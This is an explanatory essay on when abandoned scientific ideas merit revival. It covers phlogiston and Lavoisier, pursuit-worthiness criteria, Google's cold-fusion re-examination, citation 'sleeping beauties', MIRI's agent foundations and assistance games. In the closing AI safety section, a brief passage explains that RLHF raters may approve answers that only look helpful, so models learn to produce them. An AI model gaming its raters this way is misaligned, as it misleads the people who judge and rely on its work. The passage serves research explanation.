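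Siegfried claimed that chemists had disproved Lavoisier's central assumptions by about 1815. Kusch counters with Perrin's reply that this takes too narrow a view of Lavoisier's achievement. Lavoisier had also started a powerful programme of research on combustion, minerals, organic substances, fermentation and respiration, and later chemistry grew out of it without another upheaval. By a Whig's standards, then, phlogiston deserves more credit than triumphalists give it, but Lavoisier still deserves more.

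### Choosing a kind of presentism

In *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, Chang defends presentism more generally. Kuhn had advised historians to set aside the science they know, as far as possible, and try to think as their subjects did. Chang answers that historians who learned to think like Aristotle would need other historians to explain them to everyone else. Historians also have to decide what to ask, what to leave out and what counts as an explanation, and their own interests affect all these decisions.

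Chang also doesn't think that people in the past always understood their own conduct best. A historian may explain someone's actions by racism even if that person would have sincerely denied it. He also finds it awkward for historians of science to make the usual complaint that presentism distorts the past, because the complaint relies on the idea of plain objective truth, which they have done much to discredit.

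Most of this is hard to dispute, but it may seem to prove more than it does. Historians can choose a question for present-day reasons without judging past answers by present-day science. For example, a historian might study eighteenth-century ideas about metals because of an interest in modern physics, and still report only what the chemists thought. Gordin accepts that historians never escape the present completely, but thinks they can keep getting closer to doing so.

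Chang agrees that historians have a choice about how to use the present, and he discusses several kinds of presentist history:

| Kind | What the historian wants to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whig | Show how past science led to present science | Crediting Priestley with oxygen |
| Philosophical | Test a modern view of how science works | Using Lakatos's research programmes to explain the victory of oxygen |
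| Emancipatory | Show that something people now take for granted depended on past choices | Asking how one interpretation of quantum mechanics became standard |
| Pluralist | Recover good things that the dominant science has forgotten | Chang's work on phlogiston |

Chang sees some use in all of them. Whig history encourages science students, but scientists already write it, so professional historians add little by writing more. Emancipatory history is valuable too, but it is only a response to parts of the past that somebody already finds troublesome. He prefers the pluralist kind, which he also calls "loser's history".

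Historians can write about the losing side without defending it. Boantza and Gal explain what phlogiston's late defenders thought they were protecting, and their account would hold even if phlogiston had deserved to disappear. Chang, however, wants to recover abandoned ideas, so he has to decide which ones are worth the effort. He admits that there are far too many to study and that many do not deserve much attention.

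### Whose present?

Gordin thinks Chang plainly judges past ideas by the standard of present-day science. Chang regrets the loss of phlogiston because chemists who kept it might have found the electron sooner, but this counts as a benefit only to someone who already believes in electrons. Gordin adds that Chang ignores what work on phlogiston might have delayed. Physicists might have arrived at the idea of entropy later, or chemists might never have learned to identify elements by the light they give off. Nobody can know, and anyone comparing these possibilities has to use today's science.

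Gordin does not accuse Chang of ordinary Whig history. He grants that Chang states his assumptions openly, sympathizes with the losers and does not assume that current theories are correct. But he thinks historians must choose between complementary science and what he calls the Tory interpretation, which treats the past on its own terms as far as possible. He chooses the Tory interpretation, mainly because it teaches students to see the world from other people's point of view.

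Chang replies that he judges from his own present, which differs from that of orthodox scientists. Neither he nor Gordin can reject all of modern science and still think sensibly, but Chang believes he can do without a large part of it. He made a similar argument in a 2013 address to historians of science. Falk (2013), in *Hasok Chang and the disgruntled internalists*, reports that Chang compared them to art historians, who are often also critics. Chang said they need not give up all judgement, as long as they did not let current scientific orthodoxy dictate their view.

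The reply works well for experiments, since Chang did not need orthodox theory to see that water can boil above 100°C. It works much less well for phlogiston. The main benefit Chang claims for keeping phlogiston is that it could have helped chemists reach the concepts of energy and electrons sooner, and both concepts are part of orthodox modern science. If he treated electrons as dispensable, he would lose most of that argument. He could still say that chemists stopped asking why metals are alike, since they had asked that question themselves before Lavoisier.

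Gordin's choice between two kinds of history is too strict, though. A historian can work out what Cavendish believed and then ask separately whether his theory was good. For example, historians can check Cavendish's account of the lead experiment against modern atomic weights, which support it, without changing anything he said. The distortion Gordin fears begins when historians include modern knowledge in their description of what people believed, which is why Hricko objects to saying that "phlogiston" ever referred to free electrons.

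### Is Chang fair to Lavoisier?

Kusch accuses Chang of borrowing a standard from the eighteenth century. People in a scientific dispute often attribute their opponents' views to bad character or politics, and Kusch thinks Chang has adopted what phlogiston's English supporters said about Lavoisier. He notes that in *Is Water H2O?* Chang describes phlogiston's supporters as mature, pluralist and brilliant, and as amateurs who often worked with cheap equipment. Chang calls Lavoisier immature, absolutist, dogmatic and ruthless, and says his experiments cost so much that he needed government support.

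Kusch suspects that Chang is trying to make up for older histories that favoured Lavoisier, but says these no longer have much influence on historical research. Chang, however, has in mind scientists and the general public, who may not read recent historical work, and he says the story of Lavoisier as the father of modern chemistry is still surprisingly widespread. Even so, he could correct the bias in that story without introducing another.

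Kusch points out that Lavoisier paid for most of his instruments himself. He was extremely rich, but so were Cavendish and Kirwan. Priestley earned much less, but he had a very wealthy patron, the Earl of Shelburne. Priestley's laboratory was worth £600 in 1793, which Kusch puts at £60,000 today when adjusted for prices, or as much as £700,000 when adjusted for earnings.

Kusch is also unimpressed by Priestley's professions of modesty, because English naturalists had written in that style since Boyle. Priestley, like Lavoisier, knew how to promote his work. He had a commercial interest in instruments for testing air, and he readily attacked competitors who questioned them. Jean Hyacinthe de Magellan, a tireless advocate, helped him build an international network of experimenters who regarded Priestley as the founder of the study of gases.

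Kusch argues that Lavoisier was no dogmatist, citing his biographer Arthur Donovan, who writes that Lavoisier left other chemists free to accept only parts of his system. Lavoisier's closest allies disagreed with him in public, even in joint publications. Chang follows a tradition of describing their "demolition" of Kirwan's book, but Seymour Mauskopf, who has studied the exchange most closely, found it respectful on all sides. This is good evidence against "dogmatic" but weaker evidence against "ruthless", because people can be polite in print while running a determined campaign.

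Experimental skill matters more to the argument. Chang suggests that without the phlogiston chemists, Lavoisier and his friends might only have "stumbled" on some of the key experiments. Kusch replies by citing Frederic Holmes, who found that Lavoisier's reputation as a clumsy experimenter who borrowed from others began with Priestley himself. According to Holmes, Priestley had come to agree by the mid-1770s that chemists should test theories of composition by weighing, but he had little practice at it and never got stable results, while Lavoisier kept improving. This suggests that Priestley fell behind Lavoisier on a test he had himself accepted, though it does not diminish his record as a discoverer of gases.

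A writer in The New York Review of Books proposes that historians judge past ideas and practices, but not individuals, by present standards. That would be a sensible rule here, since Lavoisier's manners have no bearing on whether phlogiston deserved more work. But Chang needs his unflattering description of Lavoisier to support one claim, that Lavoisier's campaign was the main source of irrationality in the Chemical Revolution because it led too many chemists to go along with the new system. To show this, he would have to explain why the converts' stated reasons were not good enough. Kusch says that Chang does not discuss any convert's reasons, although van Marum and Kirwan both wrote theirs down. This omission weakens Chang's case more than his unflattering description of Lavoisier does.

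### Judging without hindsight

Calling an idea's abandonment premature means claiming both that the idea could still have solved problems or been tested in new ways, and that people lost knowledge by giving it up. People can often judge whether tests remain without knowing what happens later. In 1954, for example, doctors could have seen that Palmer had looked for stomach bacteria with an unsuitable stain, but they could not have known how long patients would go without the better treatment.

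Some of Chang's judgements about phlogiston don't rely on later science. Gordin quotes him asking whether it is more rational to adapt theories to new phenomena or to give "dogmatic dominance to a favoured theory". Gordin also reads Chang as blaming some of Lavoisier's converts for not living up to the values they professed. Neither criticism depends on knowing about electrons. A chemist in the 1790s could have noticed that Lavoisier's followers were neglecting Scheele's observations on chlorine.

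Scientists usually learn only later what they lost by dropping an idea, and the size of the loss does not show whether they decided well. They may test an idea fairly, drop it, and find out a century later that it was right, which is bad luck. They may also drop an idea they have hardly tested and lose nothing, because it was worthless.

Energy and electrons are therefore evidence only about what chemistry lost by abandoning phlogiston. They cannot show that chemists in 1790 should have acted differently, because no chemist then knew about them. To argue that they should have, Chang has to rely on what chemists at the time could already see had been neglected.

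## When is an abandoned idea worth reopening?

Chang admits that scientists have discarded far more ideas than anyone could revive, and that many deserved to be rejected. He mentions Thomas Hobbes's views on air, which lost to Robert Boyle's in the seventeenth century, and Le Sage's theory that gravity comes from tiny particles bombarding everything from all directions. He gives no rule for deciding which discarded ideas deserve more work. He says that only actual successes can show that recovery is possible, which is little help to someone who has to choose an idea before there are any successes.

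Other philosophers of science have studied the more general problem of how scientists should decide what to work on before they know which ideas are right.

### Pursuit and acceptance

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that scientists take several attitudes towards a theory, and that philosophers had concentrated too much on acceptance, which means treating the theory as if it were true. Scientists can also pursue a theory, which means working on it because it may prove fruitful. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer 2025) quotes Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit, in which scientists state the idea more precisely, relate it to other hypotheses, apply it to new areas, and work out and test its consequences. They can do this without believing the idea or even thinking it probable.

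Accepting a theory and pursuing it require different evidence. Before accepting a theory, scientists want it to have passed tests. When they decide whether to pursue one, those tests often have not been done yet, so they rely on analogies, rules of thumb and early hints. They can also pursue two incompatible theories at once, although they cannot consistently accept both.

Much of the dispute over the Chemical Revolution is about which theory chemists should have accepted, whereas the claim that phlogiston was abandoned prematurely is about whether anyone should have kept working on it. By 1791 chemists had good reasons to accept Lavoisier's account of metals and gases, but a few could have accepted it and still kept working on phlogiston as an explanation of heat and light. Chang therefore only has to show that phlogiston still deserved some chemists' time, not that it was as good a theory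 as oxygen. This is easier to defend, but a great many discarded ideas could meet such a low standard.

### What makes an idea worth pursuing?

Laudan argued that scientists should pursue the theory that has recently been solving problems fastest. Duerr and Fischer object that general relativity would have failed this test for about thirty years. Physicists worked on it intensively for a decade after 1915, largely neglected it from about 1925 to 1955, and then returned to it with great success. Progress was slow during the period of neglect partly because so few people were working on it. Laudan's rule does even worse with abandoned ideas, because an idea that nobody is working on solves no problems, so the rule would never recommend reopening it.

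Later proposals look at what an idea could achieve. *What Should We Do in Science?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who thinks the promise of future innovation justifies work on an idea more than its record does. The article also gives a reason to keep alternatives available: scientists will need them if their best theory runs into a crisis. Šešelja and Straßer, who argued that the bacterial theory of ulcers was worth pursuing in the 1950s, ask whether an idea has the potential to become a coherent theory.

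Duerr and Fischer treat the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits, an approach they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. They don't write it as a formula, but a simple one makes the parts easier to see:

expected value of pursuit = (p × V) + S − C

Here p is the chance that the idea succeeds, V is the value of success, S is the value of what researchers learn along the way, and C is the cost. Suppose reopening an idea costs 10 units and success would be worth 1,000. With a 2% chance of success, the expected gain is 20, twice the cost. With a 0.5% chance, the expected gain is only 5, so the work is worthwhile only if what researchers learn along the way is worth more than another 5. Even then, researchers should choose it only if they have no better use for the money.

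Scientists usually can't put real numbers on these quantities, and Duerr and Fischer don't expect them to. They want competent scientists to judge how likely an idea is to lead to a theory with virtues such as accuracy, consistency, simplicity and the ability to explain many different things. They accept that reasonable people will weigh these virtues differently. In 1791, one chemist might have valued phlogiston for connecting metals, fuels and sunlight, while another gave up on it because its supporters had not produced a consistent version.

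A better instrument can raise p in the formula, because it may detect an effect that older instruments missed, and lower C by making the experiment cheaper. Skills work in much the same way. The philosophers DiMarco and Khalifa hold that what scientists ought to pursue depends on what they are able to do. Duerr and Fischer reply that a missing skill is just another cost, since people can acquire it with enough time and money.

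By-products alone can sometimes justify a project. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, many of them argued that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider would be worthwhile either way, because ruling the particle out would be as informative as finding it. Abandoned ideas rarely offer such a guarantee. Most physicists expected the Higgs boson to exist, so its absence would have surprised them. They would learn much less from failing to find something they already thought did not exist.

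An experiment can also be worth doing even if the theory behind it is not worth pursuing. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, judges experiments partly by their expected precision, their potential for innovation and their cost. His examples are particle colliders, which can determine what a field works on for decades. Repeating an old experiment with wires and a jar of acid involves no such commitment, so it needs much less justification.

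The answer also depends on the goals of whoever is asking. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, propose that it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals. A historian who wants to understand batteries and a public agency that wants cheaper ones can therefore reach different conclusions about the same idea. Will Fleisher also distinguishes an idea's own promise from social reasons for pursuing it, such as the fact that too few other people are working on it. Social reasons often favour abandoned ideas, but they favour all of them about equally and so can't help anyone choose among them.

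Some philosophers influenced by Feyerabend doubt that any criteria can be trusted, because ideas that looked hopeless have sometimes succeeded. This is a good reason not to forbid research, but it is less useful to a funding agency, which has to turn down most proposals whether or not it has a reliable rule for choosing.

### Why did people drop the idea?

Philosophers devised most of these criteria for new ideas. But people have already tried an abandoned idea, and their reason for giving it up is evidence about its chances of success.

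| Why people dropped it | How much this counts against the idea | When to look again |
|---|---|---|
| It failed a test | A great deal, if the test was sound | The test had a fault, or covered only one version of the idea |
| A rival did better | Quite a lot, on the problems that people compared | The rival still cannot solve some of the old idea's problems |
| Nobody had the right instrument | Very little | Someone has since built the instrument |
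| Money or people ran out | Little, unless they left because the work was failing | The work was producing results when it stopped |
| Fashion changed | Little | Nobody has answered the original arguments for it |

The case for reopening an idea is weakest when the idea failed a test, though it is stronger if the test had an identifiable fault. Palmer used the wrong stain when he searched for stomach bacteria, but no such fault explains Kirwan's failure to show that metals contain inflammable air. Supporters can nearly always invent a new version of an idea that the old test doesn't rule out, as some German chemists did when they attributed the oxygen from mercury calx to hidden water. Anyone reopening an idea after a failed test should therefore say beforehand which version they will test and what result would make them stop.

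When a rival theory has done better, the case for reopening an abandoned idea depends on what the rival leaves unexplained, and that can change. In 1800 a chemist could have argued for more work on phlogiston because Lavoisier's system didn't explain why metals are alike. Physicists have since explained this with electrons, so it is no longer a reason to return to phlogiston.

The case for reopening an idea is much stronger when it was set aside because the instruments needed to test it didn't exist. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) reports that some important physics papers lay dormant for decades until a new experimental technique revived them. Continental drift is a similar case in geology. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory in the 1920s, partly because nobody could explain how continents move. They accepted a revised version in the 1960s, after surveys of the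 ocean floor supplied evidence that Wegener could not have had.

Losing funding or researchers, or going out of fashion, is weak evidence that an idea is false. General relativity had not failed any test when physicists turned to other subjects in the 1920s. But researchers often leave because results are poor, so it can be hard to tell whether an idea went out of fashion or was dropped for good reason. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If scientists drop an idea after a failed experiment and nobody works on it for thirty years, the years of neglect are not further evidence against it.

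### Cold fusion, thirty years later

In 2015 Google brought together a group of scientists to re-examine one of the most discredited claims in modern physics, that nuclear fusion can be produced at room temperature. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons had announced at the University of Utah on 23 March 1989 that they had done this. They passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. One electrode was made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported more heat than the current and any known chemical reaction could provide, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

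Physicists had strong reasons to doubt the claim. Nuclei repel one another, so fusion at a measurable rate normally requires temperatures above 20 million degrees. Fusion on the scale claimed should also have released far more neutrons than Fleischmann and Pons detected. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and before the end of the year, expert advisers to the US Department of Energy opposed setting aside money for cold fusion. A few isolated groups carried on, but most academic scientists came to avoid the subject.

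The new group suspected that this judgement might have been premature. Fusion in a metal would not violate the conservation of energy, and measuring techniques had improved since 1989. According to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (2019), the work involved about 30 graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists from Google, the University of Maryland, the University of British Columbia, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. MIT Technology Review reports that the project lasted four years and that Google spent $10 million on it. The scientists kept the project quiet while it ran, gave one another full access to their data, and reviewed each other's work before publishing.

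They chose three well-known claims to test:

| Claim | What the team did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium produces excess heat once it holds more than about 0.875 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom | Tried several ways to load palladium with hydrogen and to measure the amount | Could sustain only about 0.81; a single sample reached 0.96 |
| Nickel powder heated with a hydrogen compound produces over 10% more heat than it receives | Tested 420 samples over 16 months in calorimeters that worked at up to 1,200°C | Heat output matched energy input, to within about 8% |
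| Pulses of deuterium plasma striking palladium produce tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen | Bombarded palladium wires for periods of hours to weeks | No sign of extra tritium |

The team reported in *Nature* in May 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion, but its three results are not equally strong. The nickel experiments were a fair test because the calorimeters could have detected the amount of heat that supporters claimed. The palladium experiments did not test the claim fairly, since the team could not reliably load the metal to the level at which the effect was supposed to begin.

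For this reason the scientists maintained that the dismissal of 1989 was "perhaps premature", a view that Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) also reported. MIT Technology Review concluded the opposite, that cold fusion now looked dead. The team was right that nobody can rule out an effect under conditions nobody has created. But supporters of almost any failed idea can ask for more extreme conditions, so this is a weak reason to keep spending money. The case would be stronger if a theory predicted an effect under those conditions, but cold fusion has no generally accepted theory.

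The project also produced nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints. The researchers corrected errors in a standard measurement method that had led people to overestimate how much hydrogen palladium contains. They also published their calorimeter designs and analysis software so that anyone who still believes in the nickel effect can look for it.

Some of the same scientists continued the work at the University of British Columbia under the chemist Curtis Berlinguette. In August 2025 they reported in *Nature* that electrochemistry had increased the rate of fusion in palladium. The university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes their machine, the Thunderbird Reactor, as a benchtop particle accelerator. It fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, where some fuse with deuterium already in the metal. An electrochemical cell connected to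 the target pushes in more deuterium. The university says that one volt did what would normally take 800 atmospheres of pressure.

The team's preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, reports that the fusion rate rose by 15%, plus or minus about two percentage points, when the cell was switched on. Nature Asia reports that the reactor produced about a billionth of a watt from an input of 15 watts. It therefore used roughly 15 billion times as much energy as it released. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes the reactor as unlikely to lead to a new source of energy.

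This result does not confirm what Fleischmann and Pons claimed. They said that electrochemistry alone could make deuterium fuse, whereas the Thunderbird Reactor causes fusion by firing fast ions, which physicists already knew would work. The electrochemical cell only gives the ions more deuterium to hit. The experiment therefore reused the palladium, deuterium and electric current of 1989, but not the idea behind them. Chang's recovered experiments on boiling water and batteries also ended up fitting into current science.

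Related research continues. Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering to license a method it developed with the University of California, Davis, in which particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in deuterium-loaded metal. The laboratory attributes the effect to electron screening, in which the metal's electrons partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion. It advertises the method as a cheap source of radiation that users can turn on and off.

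In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball considers the team vindicated. Its members had argued that studying the behaviour of hydrogen in palladium could lead to useful science even if cold fusion did not exist, and they were right. In the formula, p was tiny but S turned out to be worth something. Google might have achieved more by spending the $10 million directly on hydrogen in metals, without testing cold fusion, but it might never have paid for research with a less exciting goal.

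The potential payoff was also enormous. If working cold fusion were worth $100 billion, a one in 10,000 chance of success would have justified spending $10 million. But this kind of calculation can justify almost anything, even a perpetual motion machine, if someone promises a large enough reward and insists that the chance is not quite zero. The estimated chance needs support that doesn't depend on the size of the reward, such as an identifiable gap in the earlier tests. Cold fusion had such a gap in the loading of palladium. The team spent a limited sum trying to close it and reported what it could not do, which makes the project a reasonable gamble even though the main claim failed.

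### How often does neglected work turn out to matter?

One famous case can't show how often reopening an abandoned idea succeeds. The closest thing to a systematic count comes from studies of papers that scientists ignore for years and then suddenly begin to cite. In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies science statistically, named these papers "sleeping beauties". Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* reports that by his criteria they made up about 0.01% of the papers published in a given year.

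The figure depends heavily on the definition. Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003), in *Better Late Than Never?*, followed about 450,000 papers from 1980 over 21 years. They counted a paper as highly cited if it eventually received at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, used a shorter period and a lower threshold:

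| Study | Period of neglect | Later success | Papers that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most one citation in three years | Highly cited by 2000 | 60, or about 1 in 7,500 of all papers |
| Glänzel and colleagues, stricter test | At most two citations in five years | Highly cited by 2000 | 16, or about 1 in 28,000 of all papers |
| Van Raan and Winnink | At most one citation a year, on average, for five years | At least five a year, on average, for the next five | 5,247, or about 1 in 800 of the neglected papers |

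Both studies found that a paper's prospects get worse the longer it goes unnoticed. Of all the papers from 1980, 25% received more than 15 citations by 2000, compared with only 0.3% of those that nobody had cited by the end of 1984. In van Raan and Winnink's most recent data, about one-eighth as many papers woke when the sleep was twice as long.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, wanted a measure that did not depend on such thresholds. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and then measured how far the actual citations fell below the line:

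B = the sum, from year 0 to the peak year, of (ℓ − c) / max(1, c)

In this formula, c is the number of citations in a given year and ℓ is the height of the line in that year. Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by two citations a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18, or 90. If the same peak came in year 20, again with no earlier citations, B would be 190. A paper whose citations rose by the same number each year until the peak would score zero.

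Ke and colleagues calculated B for more than 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, which is why different thresholds give such different counts. A 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide ranks near the top of their list, and scientists began to cite it heavily in 2007. The list also includes Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, whose citations rose sharply in 2002, and the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete.

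The scientists who rediscover a neglected paper usually work in other fields. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Scientists may therefore have trouble recognizing valuable neglected work in their own field, because the people who could use it work elsewhere.

None of these figures measures how often reopening an abandoned idea succeeds. Most sleeping beauties were never abandoned. For example, chemists had not tested and rejected the 1958 method; few people needed graphite oxide until researchers became interested in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms that can be made from it. Ideas that scientists tried and rejected can be very hard to find in these data. The claims of Fleischmann and Pons attracted worldwide attention at once, so their paper would be unlikely to score highly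 even if cold fusion turned out to be real.

Citations also measure whether a paper is used, not whether it is right. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a karate club. Few people noticed it for about thirty years, until network scientists began using its data as a standard test for their algorithms. Their citations don't show that Zachary's ideas about clubs had been unjustly ignored.

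Ke and colleagues left never-cited papers out of their count, as did *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), which applied a similar index. In Glänzel and colleagues' sample, 21.5% of papers had no citations after two decades. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a paper uncited after ten years to stay uncited forever. Leaving such papers out makes delayed success look more common than it is. But these counts also miss good ideas that later scientists rediscovered without citing the original.

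A success rate would require a different denominator, the number of attempts to reopen an idea. Nobody keeps a list of these attempts, and scientists often don't publish the ones that fail. The rate would also depend on how well people choose. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 abandoned ideas are worth reviving. Researchers who pick at random will succeed 1% of the time. Now suppose that they first check why each idea was dropped, and as a result keep half of the good ideas but only 2% of the bad ones. They are left with five good ideas and about twenty bad ones, so their success rate rises to about 20%.

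## What happened to AI safety approaches that were set aside?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what people actually want.

AI safety research is only about 25 years old, but researchers have already lost interest in some approaches and got stuck on others. These include a mathematical theory of agents, assistance games, AI that answers questions without acting, and debate between AI systems.

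### A mathematical theory of agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. At first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on a mathematical theory of agents, which it named agent foundations.

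In the standard mathematical model, an agent is separate from its environment. It receives information through one fixed channel, acts through another, and chooses the action with the best expected result. This describes a chess program well, but not a very capable AI, which would run on a computer inside the world it was reasoning about. Such an AI might copy itself or change its own code, and it would be too small to hold an exact model of a world that includes it. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that covers such agents, so that people could understand how one would reason before anyone built it.

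Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a framework from 2020, describe a situation as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's possible states as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. The same situation can have several tables. Someone studying a company, for instance, could treat the whole company as the agent, or one department as the agent and the rest as its environment. The boundary between agent and environment therefore depends on how someone chooses to describe the situation.

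Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners that are too small to model their world exactly. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its probability over complete hypotheses, which works well only if one of them is true. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can use an incomplete hypothesis, such as "the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%", and it picks the option with the highest worst-case average payoff. Suppose a bet pays 10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, while refusing the bet pays 3 for certain. The bet pays between 2 and 6 on average, so the reasoner refuses it because 2 is less than 3.

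By then, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main project. In 2017 MIRI had begun a largely private search for new foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network by many small adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this search had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because progress was too slow given how soon they expected human-level AI.

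MIRI scaled back its private project in 2020, but its work on agent foundations continued. The same update presented Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. Outsiders would find the private project hard to reopen because MIRI published so little of it.

MIRI set agent foundations aside in 2024. Its strategy update (MIRI, 2024) ranked policy and public communication above research, because MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time without an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. One person at MIRI disagreed with the update, arguing in a note to it that research was still what the organization did best in the long run.

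In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's work and did not claim that anyone had found a flaw in the mathematics. One reader objected that a halt to AI development is useful only if researchers use the extra time, so MIRI had good reason to keep paying for the theory. A MIRI staff member replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that it was still good for the work to exist.

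The researchers planned to continue independently. Abram Demski, one of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month, had not yet found a grant and had set up a page where the public could pay for his research. At the end of 2024, MIRI still funded some alignment research, but said that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted to suspend frontier AI research.

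Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to work on aligning superintelligent AI, lists agent foundations among the areas it wants to study. It expects researchers to find more immediate uses for some ideas from agent foundations by applying them to existing language models. Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Resolution's founders also think that AI may speed up theoretical research. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told the podcast producer 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. If so, MIRI's main reason for stopping is weaker than it was in 2024, since work that was too slow for a few people might be fast enough with AI. But a computer can check only whether a proof is correct, and researchers in agent foundations still have to decide which definitions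 capture what matters about an agent. Resolution acknowledges this and says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

### Assistance games

Developers train most AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The weakness of this method is that raters may approve an answer that only looks helpful, and the model then learns to produce more like it.

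Assistance games offer a different approach. Alan Fern and colleagues described one version in 2014. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed another in 2016, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Both try to maximize

expected total reward = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

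where each R is the reward at one step and depends on what both players do and on the hidden goal. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An assistant whose reward depends on a person's real goal has a reason to find out what that goal is. Suppose it is helping to build a house and thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain block should be brick and a 40% chance that it should be glass. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant places brick immediately, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If it watches the person for one step, learns the answer and then places the right block, it earns 1 point discounted for the delay, or 0.95 points if the discount factor γ is 0.95, so waiting is better. The assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward doesn't depend on their approval.

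According to Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, other researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks for two reasons. The assistant has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have, and computer scientists had shown that problems of this general kind can be intractable. The assistant also needs a realistic model of how people behave, or it will misread what they do. Earlier studies had used small grids with at most about 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

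Nobody seems to have formally abandoned assistance games. Supporters kept arguing for the approach, and Russell and Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also worked on *AssistanceZero*. Other developers didn't adopt it because, unlike RLHF, it didn't work on large models.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Each correct action earns a point and each wrong one loses one.

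A standard training method, proximal policy optimization, failed. Early in training the assistant did not know the plan, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong. It lost points for them and learned to do almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the method in several ways, the assistant built only about 7% of the house.

Their own method separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It builds on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by simulating many possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules of the game. The Minecraft assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict both and used its predictions in the simulations.

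The researchers also had to choose a model of human behaviour. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that built as efficiently as possible worked much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Predictions were good from models that only imitated people, but small errors accumulated and these models built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning.

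Using one of these combined models in place of a person, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial systems:

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Part of the house the assistant built | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Trained to predict what people build | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
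| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

The researchers then tried it with real people, who each built the same house several times with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the assistant that imitated an expert 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

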